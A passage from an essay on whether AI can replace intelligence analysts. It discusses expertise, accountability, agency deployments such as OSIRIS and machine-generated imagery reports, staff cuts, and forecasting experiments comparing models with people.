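Triage may help analysts develop judgment, although much of the argument for automating it assumes that it teaches them nothing. War on the Rocks placed analysts who sift data at "the bottom of the knowledge hierarchy", well below those who exercise judgment, but the two groups may be the same people at different stages of their careers. Someone who has read several hundred dull reports about an army's fuel deliveries knows what a normal month looks like, and may notice an odd one before they can explain why it is odd. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, a study intended to help designers of AI for analysts, similarly describes analysts as drawing on experience, expertise and awareness of the situation when they make decisions.

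If software did the junior analysts' routine reading, an agency might notice no harm for years. Its senior staff would still have the experience they gained by doing that reading themselves, and better tools would probably improve their work. The harm would appear when they retired and their successors lacked that experience. SCSP and ASPI wanted agencies to recruit highly trained people and improve the skills of existing staff, but training in how to use AI does not give analysts expertise in a subject such as a foreign army.

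Reading whatever arrives may also be a poor way to learn. Trainees could instead work through the reporting from past crises, commit to a forecast, and find out the same afternoon what happened. Analysts working on current events rarely get feedback that fast, and sometimes never get it. AI could assemble the cases and act as a sceptical editor. Managers could also have new analysts read a share of the raw reports every week, though this would use up some of the time that automation saved.

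These remedies are plausible, but agencies would have to fund them separately, whereas analysts used to learn through their ordinary work at no extra cost. The objection holds however good AI becomes, as long as people still make the judgments. It applies mainly to careless augmentation, which relies on expert analysts to supervise the machine but removes the work that made them experts. An agency that also let machines make the judgments would need fewer experts, although it might want some in case the machines failed.

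### Someone to answer for the judgment

A counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as delegation in *AI and Expertise*, also published in September 2026. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they delegate their senses and their "sense-making" to an intelligence service.

On this account, analysts who use AI are delegating part of the work that others have delegated to them. That is not improper in itself. Analysts have long relied on translators and satellite-image technicians whose work they could not redo themselves. But a policymaker who acts on the result needs someone in the chain of delegation to question and, if necessary, blame.

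Weissgold thought AI would never replace analysts, mainly because even programmers did not understand how generative AI reached its answers. Weissgold said nobody briefing the president could explain a judgment by replying that "the black box just told me so".

This objection rests on two requirements, an explanation and a responsible person. Better systems could meet the first. A model can already set out the reports behind a conclusion and answer questions about them. Its account may not describe how it actually reached the conclusion, but people also give tidy reasons for judgments they reached in other ways. A policymaker mostly needs to know whether the evidence supports the judgment, and another person can check that without knowing how the model works. The opacity of the systems Weissgold was describing therefore does not justify saying "never."

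However good the models became, governments would still want a person to be responsible, because of how governments work. A congressional committee can summon an official and a director can dismiss one, but doing either to software would achieve little. This protects fewer jobs than it seems to, because briefers already answer for other people's judgments and could do the same for a machine's if they understood the evidence well enough.

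Tradecraft standards would determine how much the person signing an assessment has to understand. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argued that the future of analysis depends on modernising tradecraft, and that the Intelligence Community should offer methodological rigour where others compete on speed and scale. McMahon (2024), a serving analyst who had worked on threats to the US homeland, also wrote about the subject in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* during a fellowship at Harvard. Strict standards would preserve more human work than a rule that someone must sign the assessment, because a person who has to defend every inference will need time and probably colleagues.

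### Whether AI can think

Some sceptics argue that AI cannot think and so cannot make a judgment at all. As partial support, they point out that if you ask a chatbot whether it can reason, the reply will be that it generates patterns and does not produce new knowledge.

A chatbot's answer to whether it can think is poor evidence either way. The answer reflects the model's training text and how its developer trained it to describe itself. The developer could train it to give the opposite answer without changing its ability to analyse.

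A better version of the argument is that people make sense of events partly through intuition, emotion and arguments with colleagues whose experience differs from their own, and a machine may have nothing equivalent. But there may be other ways to reach good judgments. Suppose a system gave each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about 70 of them happened, and the system also did better than analysts on the same questions. A policymaker would have good reason to consult it, whether or not it was thinking. If it lacked some kind of understanding that mattered, it should make errors, probably in unfamiliar cases, so those are the cases to test it on.

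### Analysts as judges of their own replaceability

Most people who say that analysts are irreplaceable are or were analysts themselves. They know the work best, but they also have careers, reputations and colleagues' jobs to protect. In the 2023 interview with Stanford HAI, Zegart complained that AI companies were assessing the risks of their own models, which was "akin to having students grade their own homework". The same objection applies to analysts judging whether a machine could do their job, and to reformers, who would like agencies to need the methods they have designed. ODNI also found encouragement in a competition even though the winning report made little sense.

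Even honest analysts with nothing at stake could be wrong about which parts of their work matter. Experts often recognise a situation before they can explain what they recognised. This makes their skill hard to copy, and makes it hard for them to show that the skill improves their forecasts rather than only their confidence in those forecasts.

Secrecy further limits what these sources can say. Former CIA officers submit their writing to the agency for review before they publish, and *Espionage in Our AI Future* includes thanks to the review board for its speed. They can discuss AI in general much more freely than the classified systems they have used. Retired officers' accounts also go out of date quickly, because they describe the tools in use when the officers left, and the tools change every few months. People who write essays about AI are unlikely to be typical of analysts, most of whom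 publish nothing under their own names.

A large anonymous survey would fix some of this. It could show how many analysts share Edmondson's worries or Schlickenmaier's impatience, and whether those who use AI every day are more or less worried than those who don't. But it would only measure analysts' opinions of AI. Even if every analyst in the CIA agreed that no machine could do the job, AI might still be better at it than they are.

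## What systems in use and controlled tests show

Better evidence of how well AI does analysts' work comes from systems that agencies have deployed since 2023 and from experiments outside government. The agencies have disclosed which tasks they give to AI but very little about its accuracy. The experiments measure accuracy, but on tasks that differ from classified analysis in important ways.

### OSIRIS, a chatbot for public sources

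In September 2023, the CIA confirmed that it was building a tool like ChatGPT for the whole Intelligence Community. Randy Nixon, then director of the CIA's open-source office, said it would summarise public material and then answer analysts' questions, citing sources for both, according to Popular Science's *The CIA is building its version of ChatGPT*.

Bajak (2024) reported in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* that by May 2024 thousands of analysts across the Community were using the tool, which the CIA calls OSIRIS. AI programs first sort, translate and transcribe public or commercially available material. Language models from several companies then write annotated summaries, and analysts can ask a chatbot follow-up questions. A paper from the Aspen Institute (2024) adds that OSIRIS draws on decades of curated data and that subject experts guide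 it. Until a few years earlier, open-source work had relied mainly on human labour.

An analyst covering the border dispute could ask OSIRIS what local newspapers had reported about fuel shortages, then open the articles behind the answer. OSIRIS runs only on unclassified data, so its answer would not include an intercepted order to the army. It therefore takes over much of the reading and some of the writing in open-source work, but the all-source analyst still has to combine the result with secret reporting.

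Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2024) that OSIRIS had been "an absolute home run". OSIRIS was the only large-scale use of a language model that the agency had disclosed. Thousands of people use it, which suggests that analysts find it convenient but does not establish that it improved their assessments. Mulchandani gave no error rate or measure of time saved.

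He was otherwise cautious about generative AI. According to Bajak, he compared it to a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up, and said analysts had to know with certainty where each piece of information came from. John Beieler, who led ODNI's work on AI, worried that an agency might deploy a model quickly and discover two or three years later that it contained information or behaved in ways nobody had expected.

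Keeping OSIRIS away from secrets reduces but doesn't eliminate the harm if something goes wrong. In November 2026 the CIA and ODNI confirmed a breach affecting an unclassified open-source intelligence system (Starks, 2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*). Even when every document in such a system is public, the questions analysts type into it can reveal what the government wants to know.

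### Imagery reports that no person drafted

The White House's October 2024 *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* barred agencies from producing or distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless it carried a warning clear enough for readers to recognise that. The rule therefore left room for assessments with no human author, as long as they were labelled.

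The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) was soon using such a label. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency was marking some products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* quotes him describing them as "100 percent machine-generated" and saying that combat commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed to know this when they read them. Software fills in the label, which shows whether a machine only distributed the product or also analysed the image.

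This is replacement in one of the two senses that matter here, because a machine makes a judgment and sends it to a policymaker without an analyst. NGA released neither an example nor the full text of the label, but the judgments are probably narrow, since the agency's best-known AI system, Maven, finds and tracks objects in images. A report that a depot holds 40 tanks, up from ten last week, would be useful to someone worried about an invasion, but it wouldn't explain why the tanks are there.

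NGA, in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* on its website, credits Maven with improving its models enough to "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. The claim is plausible given the truck-counting study Zegart cited, but it comes from the agency that runs the system. Whitworth himself wanted people to double-check the machine in targeting, safety of navigation and warning, the category that includes the border dispute.

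### The CIA's "autonomous" report

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave the fullest public account of the agency's plans in a speech at an SCSP event in Washington on 9 April 2026 (quoted at length in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Ellis said the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. In 2024, SCSP had given the agencies two years to move beyond experiments.

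Ellis said that "within the next couple of years" all of the CIA's analytic platforms would have AI "co-workers" to help with basic tasks. They would sort incoming material, flag trends, help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Within a decade, officers would manage teams of AI agents, and the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". Ellis promised that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" and that people would make the key decisions.

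Key judgments are the conclusions at the front of an assessment, and many busy readers stop there, so drafting them seems more than a basic task. Ellis's promise therefore means little unless analysts form their own view before they see the draft.

Accounts differ on how much people contributed to the AI-generated report. Politico called it the agency's "first-ever autonomous intelligence report", in an article that Simple News Channel (2026) reposted. SCSP, which hosted the speech, called it "AI-assisted" in its *AI+Intelligence Summit*. Eight days after the event, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went furthest, describing a report written "without human involvement", though it later softened this to "may be the first".

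None of these accounts quotes Ellis's sentence about the report, so "autonomous" and "AI-assisted" may both be paraphrases of the same words. Semafor gives no details to support its stronger version. Its claim that the report was a first is also doubtful, because ten months earlier NGA was already sending out products that it described as entirely machine-generated.

The accounts establish only that a senior official said AI had generated a CIA report. They omit the report's subject, who read it, whether anyone reviewed it, and who chose the question and the sources. A person who chose both would have shaped the answer even if AI wrote all the text. The report also may not have been finished intelligence. An attendee's blog post on Legal Tech Monitor (2026) called it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs spies. One enthusiastic blog post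 is weak evidence, but if it is right, the AI may have written up what a source said, which is raw reporting and involves much less judgment.

### Ratcliffe's reorganisation

By the summer of 2026 the CIA's leaders were talking about risk very differently from Beieler. On 30 June the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, told an Amazon Web Services conference that the CIA would not "make perfect the enemy of good" and would take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go" (Ratcliffe 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*).

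Ratcliffe had turned the Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which concentrates on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. The new directorate has no open-source duties, and Ratcliffe did not say who had taken them over. The directorate is also standardising the CIA's data so that officers can search and combine more of it. This matters for an AI co-worker too, because it can only compare reports that it can find.

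Faster buying may matter as much. New technology had often taken three years or more to reach the CIA's staff and was out of date by then. Ratcliffe wanted most purchases to take under six months. AI has improved so quickly that a three-year delay would have left analysts using systems several generations old. But shorter delays leave less time to find a model's weaknesses before analysts depend on it.

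Ratcliffe agreed with Ellis on the division of labour. He said that good intelligence needs good judgment, and that "only people can decide which path to follow". Their statements are policy commitments, which a later director could drop.

### Staff cuts since 2025

The agencies have been shrinking while they adopt AI. In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Trump administration planned to cut about 1,200 posts at the CIA over several years, partly by hiring fewer people, and thousands more at other intelligence agencies. That August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced that her office, ODNI, would cut its staff by more than 40% and save over $700 million a year.

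Officials gave reasons for the cuts that had nothing to do with AI. Gabbard called ODNI bloated and inefficient and accused the wider Community of leaks and politicised intelligence. The CIA said Ratcliffe wanted a workforce suited to the administration's priorities. The timing also suggests that AI was not the cause, at least at the CIA, which planned its cuts about a year before Ellis described AI co-workers as something still to come.

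AI could still help agencies cope with the cuts. According to a Nextgov headline from August 2025, the federal chief information officer said the administration hoped AI would "mitigate staffing losses". The remark was about the whole government, but applied to intelligence it would mean that agencies cut staff first and then use AI to fill the gap. If that works, managers will have less reason to refill the posts, and AI will have replaced some analysts without anyone having decided to replace them.

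NGA's experience is closer to Deloitte's prediction that agencies would keep their staff and do more. In an interview on Audioboom, Whitworth said the volume of imagery from space had grown substantially over 15 years while the number of people assigned to interpret it had not. But he also told Via Satellite (2025) that an AI could be "as productive, in some cases, as a human", a claim that budget officials could use to argue for fewer analysts.

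Agencies are also changing whom they want to employ. Novelly (2026) reports in *AI skills are becoming part of the hiring baseline* that NGA now treats skill with AI and data as a core expectation for new and existing staff. Ellis told a conference in September 2026 that the CIA needed a more technology-focused workforce, MeriTalk reported. To tell whether AI is removing analysts' jobs, one would need to know which offices lost staff and whether those offices had adopted AI, but the CIA's staff numbers are classified.

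### People working with and without AI

Contractors and officials often cite successes instead of tests. Bajak reports that in Sable Spear, a 2019 Defense Intelligence Agency project on the fentanyl trade, the contractor Rhombus Power used AI to find twice as many companies and 400% more people in illegal or suspicious commerce than human analysts had found alone. The longer list is better only if the added suspects are guilty. Rhombus also gave Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine an 80% chance four months in advance. One success, though impressive, is weak evidence of the system's accuracy without its other forecasts.

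Controlled experiments avoid this problem by comparing similar people on the same task. The experiment closest to the agencies' own work came from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA, the Intelligence Community's research agency, ran before ChatGPT was released. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter, Abbas and colleagues, 2023) describes how 1,085 volunteers forecast 398 real-world questions over eight months. A system that combined their forecasts with those of statistical models was more accurate than a human-only baseline. Skilled forecasters who saw the machine's predictions also did better than those who saw only historical data. The experiment is one of the few that bear on jobs as well as tasks, because the researchers thought such systems might need fewer people to cover the same number of questions.

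Schoenegger, Park, Karger and colleagues ran a similar test with a language model in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024). They gave 991 people forecasting questions and one of three assistants. One group used a version of GPT-4 instructed to follow the habits of the best human forecasters. Another used the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened before. The control group used an older model that offered no forecasts. Both GPT-4 groups were roughly a quarter more accurate than the control group.

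Surprisingly, even the biased assistant improved participants' accuracy, perhaps because it supplied facts they had not thought of. In an unplanned analysis that left out one unusual question, the good assistant improved accuracy by over 40% and the biased one by under 30%, so quality did seem to matter. Intelligence analysts usually know their subject far better than these volunteers did, so a model would have less to add.

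*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, such as developing and marketing a new product, consultants with AI finished about 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better than the work of those without it.

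The researchers also designed a task that the model was likely to get wrong. Consultants had to recommend a strategy from a spreadsheet and a set of interviews, and they had to read the interviews closely to avoid being misled by the numbers. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer, but their recommendations were better written, even when wrong. The task is close to what an all-source analyst does because it combines figures with remarks from people who know the organisation.

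GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models would probably solve that case. But the finding that people did not notice when a problem was beyond the model's ability should still hold. A stronger model fails on harder problems, where its users are even less able to spot a mistake.

Familiarity with AI affects how far people trust it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a simulated security task, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If analysts behave the same way, an agency faces the most risk soon after it introduces a tool, when its analysts have had only brief training. However, identifying an aircraft takes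 seconds, and an analyst with a week and several colleagues has more chances to catch an error.

These experiments all tested AI as an adviser to a person making a choice. IARPA's REASON programme is closer to the co-workers that Ellis described. It funds systems that read an analyst's draft and point out further evidence and the strengths and weaknesses of the argument. The analyst has already formed a view by then, which avoids much of the danger of starting from the machine's answer.

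### Models against expert forecasters

An AI that is to make judgments by itself should be compared with a good analyst. The closest public test compares models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani, Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison using questions about events that have not happened yet, so that no model can have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets and others from data series, including counts of armed clashes.

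The benchmark uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. That is roughly the difference between always giving the correct answer a 72% probability and always giving it 68%.

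The gap between models and superforecasters was already small and closing. The institute extended the trend and projected that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. The Guardian had reported a month earlier that a system from the British company ManticAI came eighth in a summer forecasting cup whose entrants were mostly people. Models have improved a great deal since, so these results are best read as a lower limit on what AI can do now.

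Such a tournament could include the question "Will the army attack before winter?", but intelligence analysts would have to answer it from different evidence. Tournament forecasters work from public information, and hardly anyone forges documents to mislead them. Analysts face opponents who hide and falsify evidence. In Bajak's article, Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle whose pieces an opponent keeps stealing. Superforecasters and models would both lose some accuracy in those conditions, but it isn't known which would lose more.

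A forecast is also only part of an assessment. A policymaker who reads that there is a 70% chance of an attack will want to know what is driving it and what might prevent it, and the Brier score doesn't measure the quality of those explanations.

Secrecy makes a fairer test difficult but not impossible. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what later happened, and found the analysts accurate and, if anything, too cautious. A US agency could score a model on the same secret reporting its analysts receive. The questions would need to have outcomes that are still unknown, because a model trained after February 2022, for example, has Russia's invasion of Ukraine in its training data. The agency would then have to wait months or years for enough answers, and by then it would probably have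 replaced the model.
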